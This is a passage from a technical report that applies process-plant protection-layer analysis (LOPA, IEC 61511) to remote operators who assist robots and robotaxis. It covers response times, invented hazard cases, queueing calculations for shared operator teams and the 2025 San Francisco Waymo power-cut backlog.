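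Entec tried the method on only a sample of scenarios at two companies, each with a control room that ran two continuous units. The assessment found an unacceptable risk at a third control room, where one person ran a batch process alone. If that person were incapacitated at night, it was unclear how anyone would detect an alarm or a toxic gas leak. A recent hazard study had found the same problem, which gives the method some support. Brabazon and Conlin consider the method resistant to manipulation, but one participant at an industry seminar called it very subjective and dependent on the auditor. This criticism applies most to the judgement of whether a response is feasible, so timed exercises with both units upset at once would be better evidence than a discussion.

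The report recommends assessing any staffing change before it takes effect and again within six months. A company that merges two control positions should review its LOPA credits at the same time, because the worksheets for both units may still be based on an operator with no other tasks.

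## Whether a remote operator's response to one robot would qualify

A remote operator who helps a robot in a warehouse or on a street works much like a control room operator. Both learn of problems through sensors and act through equipment that may fail. An analyst can therefore test both against the same conditions, although IEC 61511 applies only to process plants.

A short search found no published LOPA of a remotely supervised robot. The closest work it found is *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023), which applies LOPA to people working with AI in process plants. It multiplies the failure probabilities of four layers: the BPCS, an alarm with operator intervention, the SIS and a manual shutdown. The formula treats the alarm response and the manual shutdown as independent, which would be wrong if the same operator had to do both. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026)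 reports that the particle physics laboratory CERN has applied a protection-layer method to a system that aligns accelerator equipment remotely, but that equipment does not move among people. The four robot cases below and their verdicts are therefore this report's own application of the plant conditions. Any figure in them without a named source is invented.

Using human reliability analysis, Grabbe, Brettschneider and Bengler (2024), in *The work organization in teleoperated driving*, estimate an error probability of 0.01 to 0.3 when a remote operator chooses between paths or guides a manoeuvre. *A hybrid human reliability analysis approach* gives a reliability of 0.888, or a failure probability of about 0.11, for an operator on shore controlling an uncrewed ship. If the rest of the chain worked on 94.1% of demands, as in the invented alarm loop used earlier, the whole function would have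 a PFD of 0.07 to 0.34 for the vehicle and 0.16 for the ship.

These figures are compatible with a claim of 0.1 but give it little support. Grabbe and colleagues had no suitable data on remote driving, so they took their range from Swain and Guttmann's nuclear handbook, which is probably also the source of the plants' 0.1. The ship figure comes from a model that relies on expert judgement. Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Autonomy Teams*, list the factors that affect people who supervise driverless fleets, such as network delay and task switching, but do not assign probabilities to them.

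### Answering a request, noticing trouble and ordering a stop

A remote operator may answer a robot's request for help, notice trouble that the robot has not reported, or order the robot to stop. A risk analysis has to treat these three jobs separately.

Answering a robot's request is the remote task most like responding to an alarm, because a signal directs the operator to one robot and one decision. In early 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how they use remote staff for automated vehicles, and most described answering requests. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, limits its specialists to giving information or advice when a truck requests it. Waymo, which runs robotaxis, told the senator that its agents do not passively monitor vehicles to spot when one needs help. Tesla's operators watch a queue of requests and connect to a vehicle only when the software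 assigns it to them.

Even so, most of these requests would not meet the IEC definition of an alarm, which requires a timely response. Waymo's vehicles may request help even when they can confidently proceed, and they resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. To claim credit, a company would have to identify the few requests where a late or wrong answer could hurt somebody and give them a separate signal. Identifying them may be difficult. Correa-Jullian and colleagues point out that companies intend remote help for situations that are not safety-critical, but real traffic may not allow a clear distinction or leave time to judge the risk.

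Noticing trouble that the robot has not reported is supervision, like watching a level gauge that has no alarm limit. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, had 27 people watch a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels. The robot got stuck at a planned point in each tunnel, and participants could step in once per tunnel by giving it a new waypoint. The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the more experienced participants, who waited until closer to the point of failure, apparently because they expected the robot to recover on its own.

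That patience makes sense when waiting leaves only a few metres of tunnel unexplored, but it could be fatal if the robot is heading for a person. The participants also had only one robot to watch and knew that it might run into difficulty. The experiment therefore gives no failure probability for an operator who has to notice a rare problem during an ordinary shift.

Whether a remote operator's order to stop the robot can be credited depends on what prompts it. If an alarm prompts the order, the stop is the final step of an alarm function, like pressing the shutdown button in a control room. If the operator gives the order after happening to see something on the video, it is part of supervision.

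One experiment did measure spoken interventions. *HATS* (2026) describes a system in which one person directs several robot arms, partly by voice, to collect training data. In collision tests, 90% of interventions succeeded, while the arms failed every test without supervision. The only failure was a speech-recognition error. One failure at a 90% success rate implies ten tests, which gives a 95% upper bound of 0.39 on the failure probability. The arms also had a physical emergency stop, which a remote operator could not reach.

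### Measured response times

Few public figures cover a complete remote response. The most useful measurement comes from *Quantifying the Remote Driver's Interaction with 5G-Enabled Level 4 Automated Vehicles* (2024), in which researchers at Newcastle University timed remote drivers of a 40-tonne electric truck on a real delivery route. When the truck reached a limit of its automation, it stopped and sent a request for help. The researchers measured the time from when the driver had authority to respond until the driver's first movement or word. The drivers sometimes watched the truck drive itself and sometimes read from a tablet.

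*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reviews how long drivers inside automated cars take to regain control. These drivers have no network delay and a full view of the road, so their times are only a comparison for those of remote operators. Figures for network delay come from the companies' replies, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which analyses those replies, and from a remote train-driving trial in Europe's Rail's *D38.2 Results of GoA1 remote controlled stabling* (2026).

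| Source | Interval | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Vehicle's request to delivery of advice, average | "A matter of seconds" |
| Newcastle truck trial | Authority to respond to first movement, while watching | 2.9 s on average |
| Newcastle truck trial | The same, while reading | 8.2 s on average |
| Review of drivers inside the car | Takeover time | 2.72 s on average; study means from 0.69 to 19.79 s |
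| *HATS* | Recognising a spoken command | 1.5 s |
| Europe's Rail | Camera to the operator's screen | 0.15–0.20 s |
| Waymo | Network, one way, median | 0.15 s for American centres, 0.25 s for those abroad |
| May Mobility (driverless shuttles) | Network, one way | 0.10–0.14 s usually, 0.5 s at worst |

The operator accounts for most of the response time, although Markey's office compares the companies on network delay. Truck drivers took 5.3 seconds longer to first react when they were reading instead of watching, which is about twenty times Waymo's one-way delay from abroad. They also took 4.2 seconds longer to decide. An agent waiting in a general pool has not been watching the vehicle that needs help, so the agent's response time is probably closer to that of the drivers when they were reading.

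Waymo's average response time is of limited use to a risk analyst, who needs to know how often a response takes too long. If nine replies take 1 second each and one takes 41 seconds, the average is 5 seconds, but one reply in ten misses a 30-second deadline. The average also covers every kind of request, including simple checks of whether a car is clean.

### Four robots in trouble

Each column of the table describes one invented case in which the operator has live video, can send commands to the robot and can telephone people on site.

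| | Person ahead | Stopped on a road | Blocking a fire exit | Overheating battery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Robot moving at 1.5 m/s hits a person 3 m away | A car hits the delivery robot or swerves into somebody | People cannot get out during a fire | The battery catches fire in an occupied warehouse |
| Cue | None, if the robot has not detected the person | Robot reports that it cannot proceed | None, unless the robot's map marks the exit | Temperature alarm |
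| Time | 2 seconds | No fixed deadline; the danger lasts until the road is clear | A fire may start at any moment | 20 minutes to the point of no return, 30 to the fire |
| Written response | Order a stop | Move to the kerb; if that fails, send staff and alert the police | Clear the door; if that fails, call the building | Move to an isolated bay and warn staff on site |
| Means of action | Stop command over the network | Suggested path or slow remote driving | Suggested path, or somebody on site pushes the robot | Drive command and telephone |

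### A person three metres ahead

The operator has only part of the two seconds to respond. If the robot brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared, it needs one second and 0.75 metres to stop, so braking must start within 1.5 seconds. If the video takes 0.2 seconds to reach the operator and the command takes another 0.2 seconds to reach the robot, the operator has 1.1 seconds left to see the person, decide and press a button. Remote truck drivers who were already watching took 2.9 seconds on average to make their first movement. A spoken command would fail even with an instant decision, because recognising it took 1.5 seconds in *HATS*. If the person were walking towards the robot, the operator would have even less time.

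For an operator with average reactions, the person would have to be at least 5.7 metres away if the operator was watching, and 13.7 metres away if the operator was reading. Those distances allow only for the first movement and leave no margin for slower reactions.

Even if the operator could respond in time, the response would not qualify as a protection layer. If the robot detects the person, it should brake by itself, and that automatic stop is the protection layer. As with a plant trip, an operator who is only notified of the stop adds no protection. Waymo divides the work in the same way, since its vehicles handle collision avoidance and their requests to remote agents are not designed for that purpose.

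If the robot fails to detect the person, nothing triggers an alarm. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (2025) includes a hazard analysis of detection failure in a robot that treats crops with ultraviolet light, which can injure people. When a worker approaches from the side at the end of a row, the robot may detect them only when they are less than 3.6 metres away and switch the light off too late. The analysis rates this outcome as critical and probable. A request for help triggered by the same detection would come just as late.

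A separate sensor, such as a camera on the warehouse ceiling, could raise an alarm that the robot's own sensors had missed. This weakens the argument that no alarm can sound, but it doesn't strengthen the case for crediting the operator. A sensor good enough to warn a person within two seconds could send the stop command directly to the robot, so the 1.1 seconds would no longer matter.

### A delivery robot stopped on a road

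Motional, another robotaxi company, describes a common sequence in which the vehicle meets something unusual, comes to a safe stop and then asks for help. The stop gets the credit for avoiding whatever was ahead. But if the vehicle stops in a traffic lane, the stop creates a second hazard, which the remote operator may end. The rule that a robot's own stop leaves no credit for the human therefore applies to each hazard separately. The collision the stop prevents and the collision it may cause belong in separate rows of the worksheet.

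This second hazard has no point of no return that the operator can plan for, because a car may come along after ten seconds or ten minutes. What the operator can do is shorten the time the robot spends on the road. Suppose field staff would take 20 minutes to remove it and a successful remote response takes one minute. If the response fails one time in ten, the average time on the road is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 minutes

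and, if every minute is equally dangerous, the risk falls by a factor of 6.9. To reach 10, the whole response, including the network and the robot's motors, could fail on only about 5% of occasions. If a successful response took two minutes, even one that never failed would only just reach 10.

A lost connection can both stop a robot and prevent it from alerting an operator or receiving help. Motional's vehicles make a controlled stop if they lose their connection during a support session, and Nuro's vehicles go to a safe state when the connection is lost completely. If three in ten of a delivery robot's stops halfway across a road had this cause and the connection did not return, the average time on the road would be 8 minutes and the factor would fall to 2.5. In the train trial, a music festival with 17,500 visitors next to the test site overloaded the network and made remote operation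 impossible. A crowd could also overload the network in a busy street, where a stopped robot is most in the way.

The operator also needs a way to move the robot. Waymo has a tool that moves a stopped car from a fast road onto the shoulder at 2 miles an hour, but says nobody has used it outside training. Tesla lets its operators drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort, so that the car doesn't have to wait in a dangerous position for someone to arrive. Neither tool helps if the car has broken down. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people steering a mobile robot slowed down significantly once the communication delay rose from 200 to 300 milliseconds. Slow driving is safer for the robot's surroundings but keeps the robot on the road longer.

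Aurora does not rely on the operator for safety. It requires that an unanswered request not affect a truck's safety, and that the truck make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. In LOPA terms, the company has set the remote operator's PFD to 1. A delivery robot could meet the same standard by starting to cross only when it could finish or turn back without help, but this would not cover a breakdown halfway.

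### A robot in front of a fire exit

A robot that stops in front of a fire exit may not detect a problem. Its motors and sensors work, nobody is close to it, and it may be waiting for a lift as planned. Unless its map marks the exit, the robot sends no request, and the operator has to notice on the video that the exit is blocked. If the map does mark the exit, it is better to forbid the robot to stop there, so that the operator has to deal only with breakdowns.

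Suppose robots block the exit ten times a year, for two hours each time if nobody notices. The exit is then blocked for 20 hours a year, or 0.23% of the time. An alert and a ten-minute response would reduce this to 1.7 hours a year, a twelvefold improvement. But if the building's fire assessment already assumes a clear exit, the response earns no further credit, for the same reason that repairing a faulty safety system in a plant earns none.

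A remote operator's response is much weaker if it begins only after the fire alarm sounds. People may reach the door within a minute, and the robot company may not receive the building's alarm. The fire, which is the initiating event, may also disable part of the response by cutting power to the wireless network. A person at the door who can push the robot aside is a better barrier, provided that the robot's brakes release and it is light enough to move.

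### A battery that heats up slowly

The battery case is the only one of the four with both a clear alarm and plenty of time. If the operator detects the alarm within 1 minute, takes 5 minutes to decide and needs 6 minutes to get the robot to an isolated bay, the response takes 12 minutes. That is within the 20 minutes available and less than half of the 30 minutes between the alarm and the fire. At 1.5 metres a second, the robot can travel 540 metres in 6 minutes if no closed door or busy lift holds it up.

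Independence is harder to achieve. Many batteries have a controller that measures their temperature and disconnects them when they get too hot. If the alarm uses the same sensor, a false low reading disables both the alarm and the automatic cut-off. The cut-off can also prevent the operator's response, because a robot with a disconnected battery cannot drive to the bay. The danger may remain even then, since a damaged cell can keep heating up after the current is cut. The design has to leave enough power for the journey, or the written response has to switch to clearing people away from the robot.

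If the robot always drove itself to the bay when the alarm sounded, the automatic journey would be the protection layer and the operator would get no credit. A company may still prefer a human decision because the shortest route might take a dangerous battery through a crowded packing area. That is a sound reason to involve an operator if the operator can see where people are along the whole route, not just in front of the robot.

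The next table brings the tests together.

| Condition | Person ahead | Stopped on a road | Blocking a fire exit | Overheating battery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An alarm calls the operator | No | Yes | Only if the map marks the exit | Yes |
| The cause leaves the response intact | No | Not if the connection failed | Not if the fire cuts power or network | Yes, with a separate sensor |
| The response is fast enough | No | It shortens the danger | Only before a fire starts | Yes |
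| The operator can act | Too late | Not if the robot is broken | Not if the robot is broken | Yes, while the robot can drive |
| Possible credit | None | Some, probably below 10 | None beyond the exit's own | Up to 10, with proof |

### Margins for a decision made from video

Plant rules that require at least 5, 10 or 20 minutes for an operator to respond would exclude almost every remote response to a robot. Robot companies could reasonably object that those minimums allow time for walking to valves and diagnosing complicated processes. A remote operator who sees a robot stopped beside a kerb only has to look at the picture and choose a path, and Waymo's experience suggests that people can often do this in seconds.

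The objection is reasonable for simple decisions about a robot that has already stopped. But operators still have to work out which robot they are looking at, which way it faces and what lies outside the picture. They may also misread the scene and need to correct themselves. A suitable allowance might be 10 seconds to receive the request, 15 to understand the scene, 10 to decide and 5 to send the command, or 40 seconds in all. With the same twofold margin as in the plant examples, the robot would have to be able to wait 80 seconds. These times are placeholders, and a company should replace them with figures based on its own slow responses, such as the time within which 95% of answers arrive.

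Battery alarms should keep the longer minimum response times used in process plants. A battery hazard is hard to see on video because a camera doesn't show heat or smell, and the operator may have to work out whether the sensor or the battery is at fault. A short minimum is suitable for decisions the operator can make from the video alone.

### Daily practice on routine requests

Remote operators respond to requests all day, which gives them one apparent advantage over most plant operators. Under the practice factor that Bridges and colleagues use, 250 practices a year would give a human error probability of about 0.0008.

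That figure applies only if the requests resemble the dangerous one. If an operator answers 5,000 requests a year and one in 10,000 concerns an overheating battery, the operator sees that problem once every two years on average. The same method then gives a failure probability of 0.033, about forty times as high, or 0.067 after doubling for stress. With the doubled figure and equipment that works on 94.1% of demands, the whole function would have a PFD of 0.12 and miss the target.

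Routine work may even make the rare case harder, because operators who should almost always approve the robot's plan may learn to approve quickly. According to Markey's office, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote operator. The companies had all assured the senator that their vehicles would reject dangerous advice. The report does not establish whether habit contributed to the error, but it shows that a remote operator's answer can start a dangerous sequence as well as end one. An operator should get no credit for catching a danger that their own answer caused.

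Daily work still keeps operators familiar with the screens, the controls and the robot's usual behaviour, so they need less time to understand a scene, but it can't replace drills on the dangerous request. Waymo requires certification for each type of request and recertifies its agents every six months, partly with playback of real events. If a company included the battery alarm in such a programme, two practices a year would reduce the estimated error, again doubled for stress, to 0.029 and the PFD of the whole function to 0.086.

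Long shifts could undo this improvement. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts, and in the adapted method, working a 12-hour day multiplies the error probability by 5. That would raise the estimate from 0.029 to 0.145, which is too high to credit the response. Aurora's design does not rely on the specialists' answers, but a company whose design did would have to include the multiplier in its estimate or shorten the shifts.

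All seven companies declined to tell Markey's office how often their staff intervene, so nobody outside the companies can check how rare the dangerous requests are. Without counts of each type of request, outsiders also cannot estimate the demand on the operator or how much relevant practice the operator gets.

### Documents for a claim of 0.1

Suppose a company wants to claim a PFD of 0.1 for a remote operator who prevents an overheating robot battery from burning in an occupied warehouse. Its file would need the following:

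- The scenario. The file names the cause, such as a damaged cell, gives its yearly frequency and excludes causes that would also silence the alarm, such as a failed battery controller.
- The alarm. A temperature sensor separate from the automatic cut-off triggers a signal that operators can't confuse with routine requests, and the company has test records for both.
- The time. Trials from the most distant part of the warehouse show how long the slow responses take, including the wait for a free operator. The company compares them with battery tests that establish when the fire would start.
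- The written response. It gives the route to the bay, the point at which the operator stops checking and acts, and whom to call if the robot does not move within a minute.
- The drills. Staff inject a test signal without warning, on all shifts, and the robot actually drives to the bay. At least 29 such tests without a failure would support 0.1 for the whole chain.
- The other work. The file shows that an operator can drop everything else for this alarm. In *Introducing ROADS* (2025), operators attended to vehicles' requests more slowly as the number of parallel requests rose from one to four.

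Regulators have begun to consider some of the same points. The Swiss Association for Autonomous Mobility (SAAM) describes a federal report on minimum requirements for authorising remote driving that covers network delay, false alarms and operators' skills.

The file also needs a calculation for the complete function. If the sensor, the network and the robot's drive each fail on 2% of demands and the operator on 4%, the PFD is

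1 − 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.96 = 0.096

which just meets the claim. The network appears once because the alarm and the command use the same connection. If that connection were down on 5% of demands instead of 2%, the operator could fail on no more than 1.4%, and the company would probably do better to install a second connection than to ask for more training.

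## One team of operators for a whole robot fleet

To get credit for the battery alarm, a company has to show that an operator can stop other work and respond when it sounds. That is harder when one team answers requests from hundreds of robots, because an urgent request may have to wait for a free operator. If it waits too long, the response fails however well the operator handles it, so the PFD has to include the chance of too long a wait.

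### The chance of waiting too long

Let t be the spare time, meaning how long a request can wait for an operator and still leave enough time for the response. Let q be the probability that the rest of the chain fails when an operator does pick up the request in time. Then

PFD = P(wait > t) + P(wait ≤ t) × q

In an invented case, 5 operators receive 90 requests an hour and spend 2 minutes on each on average. The spare time is 1 minute and q is 0.05. The requests keep 1.5 × 2 = 3 operators busy on average, a figure called the offered load. The Erlang C formula, which comes from the planning of telephone exchanges, gives the chance that a request has to wait at all. For N operators and an offered load of R, it is

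P(wait) = B / (A + B)

where A is the sum of Rᵏ/k! for k from 0 to N − 1, and B is (Rᴺ/N!) × N/(N − R). Here A is 16.4 and B is 5.06, so the chance is 0.236. Technion's *Economies of Scale*, a formula table from the Israeli university, gives the next step. Among requests that wait, the share that wait longer than t shrinks exponentially with the number of spare operators, N − R:

P(wait > t) = 0.236 × e^(−(5 − 3) × 1/2) = 0.087

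The PFD is 0.087 + 0.913 × 0.05 = 0.13, which is too high for a claim of 0.1. In about two-thirds of the failures, the operator answers too late.

| Operators | Requests an hour | Waiting over 1 minute | PFD | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90 | 8.7% | 0.13 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 90 | 2.2% | 0.071 | 14 |
| 5 | 135 | 59% | 0.61 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 135 | 1.8% | 0.067 | 15 |

A sixth operator is enough to meet the claim at 90 requests an hour. If requests rise by half, to 135 an hour, and the team stays at five, most of the protection is lost, even though the operators are still idle 10% of the time. At 150 requests an hour, five operators have no spare capacity, and the queue grows for as long as that rate lasts.

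The formula assumes that requests arrive randomly and independently, that handling times vary randomly around the average, that any operator can take any request, and that the team answers requests in order of arrival. The fixed 5% is also a simplification, because operators who can see a growing queue may hurry and make more mistakes.

### Urgent requests first

Answering in order of arrival is a poor rule when most requests are routine. Suppose the system moves urgent requests to the front, and they are rare enough that they almost never queue behind each other. If all five operators are busy, an urgent request then waits only until the first one finishes, and together they finish 2.5 requests a minute. The chance of waiting over a minute is 0.236 × e^(−2.5), or 1.9%, and the PFD falls from 0.13 to 0.068. At 135 requests an hour, the PFD falls from 0.61 to 0.11, which is nearly good enough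 without extra staff.

If operators may also interrupt routine work, the wait almost disappears and the PFD approaches 0.05. The interruption leaves a robot partway through its instructions, so the company has to check that the robot can wait safely.

Priority helps only if the software can recognise the urgent requests. At the higher rate, if it labels one in ten of them as routine, the PFD rises from 0.11 to 0.16. If it marks most requests as urgent, operators are back to answering in order of arrival, much as they were at Milford Haven with its high-priority alarms.

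### Requests that arrive together

The assumption that requests arrive independently is the weakest of these. A power cut can shut off every traffic light in a district, a network fault can stop every robot in a warehouse, and a bad software update can make a whole fleet request help with something it handled the day before. Each of these events produces many requests within minutes, and some may also create the danger the operators are supposed to deal with.

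Suppose 40 robots briefly lose their connection and all request help when it returns. If each request takes 2 minutes, five operators answer the first five at once and reach the last five after 14 minutes. With a spare time of 1 minute, 35 of the 40 answers come too late. Yet if this happened once a day and the team had no other requests, the operators would be busy for only about 1% of their time, and a manager who looked at that figure would probably think the team was too large.

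*How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2025) proves that this happens with large batches in general. A service with low utilisation can still make people wait, and its staffing has to grow in direct proportion to the batch size just to keep waiting from becoming certain. In the example, it would take 40 operators to pick up every request within the minute, and with 80 robots it would take 80.

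*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019), an earlier version of their work, is about remote centres for driverless cars. Its batches come mainly from a single car. The system turns the car's request into many simulated versions of the road ahead, and different operators judge them. More simulations should make the car better prepared, but they also create more work at once. The paper distinguishes between starting at least part of a batch immediately and starting all of it immediately. A safety claim needs the second target, because the one robot in real danger may be last in line.

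Bursts don't have to be common to ruin a credit. With priority and 90 requests an hour, the invented team has a PFD of 0.068 on ordinary days. If nobody answers in time during a burst, and a share s of the dangerous requests arrive in bursts, the PFD is

0.068 × (1 − s) + s

which passes 0.1 once s exceeds about 3%. The company therefore needs to know how many of its dangerous requests are likely to come during a power cut or a network fault.

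### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis stood at intersections with their hazard lights on, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). The company halted its service until the next day.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that choice. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in requests that created a backlog, and the late answers added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages.

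The overload built up over several hours. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told a city hearing that the cars handled the early part of the blackout and that requests mounted as it continued into the evening, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Waymo was still serving customers at 4 p.m. and paused service at 6 p.m., according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026). At 5:46 p.m., the mayor had texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. A limit on the number of queued requests might have stopped the service sooner.

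Wang (2026) reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. San Francisco told the state regulator that its fire department had reported three events in which the cars directly affected the department's response. Waymo described these obstructions as "a small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

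The backup, a telephone hotline that emergency services use to reach Waymo, failed at the same time. Dispatchers called it 31 times that evening, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* reports that one dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes. In the county transportation authority's (SFCTA) summary of the hearing, Waymo said the surge in requests had delayed the hotline as well. An analyst would have been wrong to credit the remote agents and the hotline as two independent layers.

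Accounts of the cause differ. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* states that the cars lost contact with the company when the 5G network failed, but it also reports Waymo's account of an overwhelmed system. Both may have happened in different places. The remedy depends on the cause, since more agents would shorten a queue but could not reach a car without a connection. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent fault in the cars' software.

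Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some of the robotaxis blocking the streets were also blocking other robotaxis, so particular cars might have to be moved first. In a queue that treats each car separately, an agent may spend two minutes on a car that can't move until a colleague has dealt with the one in front.

After the outage, Waymo updated its cars with information about regional power cuts so they can cross dark intersections more decisively. It also promised better emergency procedures and more training for emergency services. The update reduces the number of requests for confirmation, which is more effective against a burst than hiring a few more agents. But if agents sometimes caught wrong decisions when handling these requests, the cars now have to get those decisions right on their own. Waymo has not published how often agents disagreed with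 the cars.

Waymo's cars were again part of a traffic jam during the 2026 Fourth of July celebrations. A large crowd can affect many cars at once, even without a power failure. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026), the mayor asked California after the jam for standards covering major events and emergencies.

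### Robots per operator

Companies have begun to disclose how many vehicles they have for each operator on duty. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents worldwide served a fleet of 3,000 cars in February 2026, or about 43 cars per agent. Elektroniktidningen's *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026) reports that the Chinese company WeRide has 40 vehicles per operator, up from 10 a year earlier, and also gives figures for Pony AI, another Chinese company.

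The last column, calculated for this report, shows how long the last vehicle would wait if every vehicle sent a request at once and each request took exactly 2 minutes.

| Company | Vehicles per operator | Wait for the last vehicle (min) |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, whole fleet | 43 | 84 |
| WeRide, 2025 | 40 | 78 |
| Pony AI | 20 | 38 |
| WeRide in Saudi Arabia | 3 | 4 |

Waymo's fleet is spread over several cities and includes cars that are not in service, so its cars are unlikely to all need help at once. The column is more useful as a warning about high ratios of cars to operators. The trade press treats a high ratio as a sign of mature technology and low costs, which is fair on ordinary days, because a car that seldom needs help takes little of an operator's time. If cars need help half as often, each operator can cover twice as many with the same waiting times. But in an event that affects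 every car, that higher ratio doubles the queue.

Whether the team is large enough depends not just on the ratio but also on how long each answer takes and how often the vehicles send requests, which the American companies would not disclose. Five operators with 43 cars each would receive 90 requests an hour if each car sent one every 2.4 hours. If each car sent one every hour, they would receive 215 an hour and could never catch up.

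### A demand every day

IEC 61511 classifies safety functions by how often the process needs them, as Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025) explain in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions*. A low-demand function acts at most once a year, a high-demand function acts more often, and a continuous function keeps the process safe all the time. The standard measures low-demand functions by their probability of failure on demand (PFD) and continuous functions by their frequency of dangerous failures per hour. It allows either measure for high-demand functions, without guidance on how to choose.

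LOPA was designed for low demand. Because it multiplies the demand rate by the PFD, the same PFD gives less safety as demands become more frequent. In Lundteigen and colleagues' example, a valve backed up by a mechanical device has to open when pressure rises in a drum that feeds a refinery-style flare. If demands increase from 2 to 20 a year, the valve function's PFD has to fall from 0.005 to 0.0005, and its target rises from SIL 2 to SIL 3.

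Suppose a fleet has 1,000 robots, and each has a dangerous demand on the operator once every two years. For a single robot this is low demand. The team that serves them all faces

1,000 × 0.5 = 500

dangerous demands a year, or one every 17.5 hours. With a PFD of 0.1, the operators fail on 50 of them, almost one a week. Not all of these failures injure somebody, because nobody may be nearby or another layer may work. But a credit that would be respectable for one alarm in a plant leaves a lot for the other layers to do.

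If the company tolerates one harmful event in a hundred years across the fleet, the other layers can let only one in 5,000 of those 50 missed responses a year lead to harm. Lundteigen and colleagues suggest that when a high-demand function has other layers behind it, its failure should be treated as the initiating event of a LOPA. The worksheet would then start with 50 missed responses a year, and the analysts would not count the operators again as a protection layer.

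The company could make the figure look smaller by stating it per robot, since 50 failures a year among 1,000 robots is 0.05 per robot. But the risk to people also depends on how many robots are around them. A warehouse with 20 such robots would have ten dangerous demands and one missed response a year. A tolerable frequency for the site should therefore cover all its robots together, just as it would cover all the causes of a fire in a plant.

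Frequent demands also change the effect of hidden faults. Suppose a software error discards battery alarms before they reach an operator. In a plant with one demand in ten years, a yearly test would probably find the fault before a real demand occurred. But in this fleet a real demand occurs within a day on average, and the protection layer fails on that demand and every later one until somebody notices. How often such faults arise and how quickly the company finds them are therefore better indicators of the risk than an average PFD between tests.

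### The case for a shared team

Pooling saves staff on ordinary days. If the invented company merges two teams of five, each with 90 requests an hour, the share of requests that wait over a minute falls from 8.7% to 1.4%, and the PFD falls from 0.13 to 0.063. Each operator's average workload stays the same, but operators from one team no longer sit idle while requests queue for the other.

A large team can also include specialists, whom no single warehouse could keep on duty all night. Waymo, for example, has an Event Response Team for collisions and contact with emergency services. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), only this team can move a stopped car.

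The fleet would also accumulate records much faster than a plant. Supporting a PFD of 0.1 requires 29 responses without a failure, which would take a plant 29 years if the alarm sounded once a year. With 500 demands a year, the fleet would have 29 responses in three weeks. The company could also compare shifts, sites and types of request, and find a weak procedure before it caused much harm.

Each of these advantages has a drawback when something goes wrong for many robots at once. Specialists are a smaller team with their own queue, so a robot that needs one can be helped only by the specialists on duty. A year of good records from ordinary days doesn't show how well the team would handle a power cut. An error in the team's shared training or software affects every site, whereas separate teams might not all make the same error.

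The saving in staff is the most misleading advantage, because it leaves the larger team less able to absorb a rise in requests. Under a common planning rule, which the Technion table includes, spare staff need to grow only with the square root of the load. A fleet ten times as large as the invented one has an offered load of 30 and needs about 37 operators instead of 50, with fewer than 1% of requests waiting over a minute. But if requests rise by 25%, the load reaches 37.5, which is more than 37 operators can handle, and the queue grows without limit. After the same rise, the small team of five would still answer about three-quarters of its requests in time.

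*Capacity Sizing Under Parameter Uncertainty* (Bassamboo, Randhawa and Zeevi, 2010) re-examines the square-root rule for services whose average arrival rate is uncertain, typically because of forecasting errors. A company that relies on operators for safety faces the same uncertainty and should test its staffing against the rate on a bad day, even if the average looks manageable.

A shared queue can also let a problem in one city delay help in another. If a power cut in one city occupies every operator, robots in other cities have to wait too. The company can prevent this by limiting the share of the team that one city may occupy, but this lengthens waits in the city that needs the most help.

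Having several control centres protects against the loss of one building. Waymo told Senator Markey that it has four "geographically redundant" locations, two in the United States and two in the Philippines, as quoted in Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi*. Suppose such a team is busy 60% of the time. If one centre with a quarter of the staff fails, the remaining staff are busy 80% of the time and can probably cope. About half of Waymo's agents are in the Philippines, so a storm or network fault that cut off both centres there would leave the others with 20% more work than they could do.

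On balance, a shared team is better for routine help. Its ordinary performance can support a safety credit only if the company has also addressed the case where all the robots request help at once.

### When nobody answers

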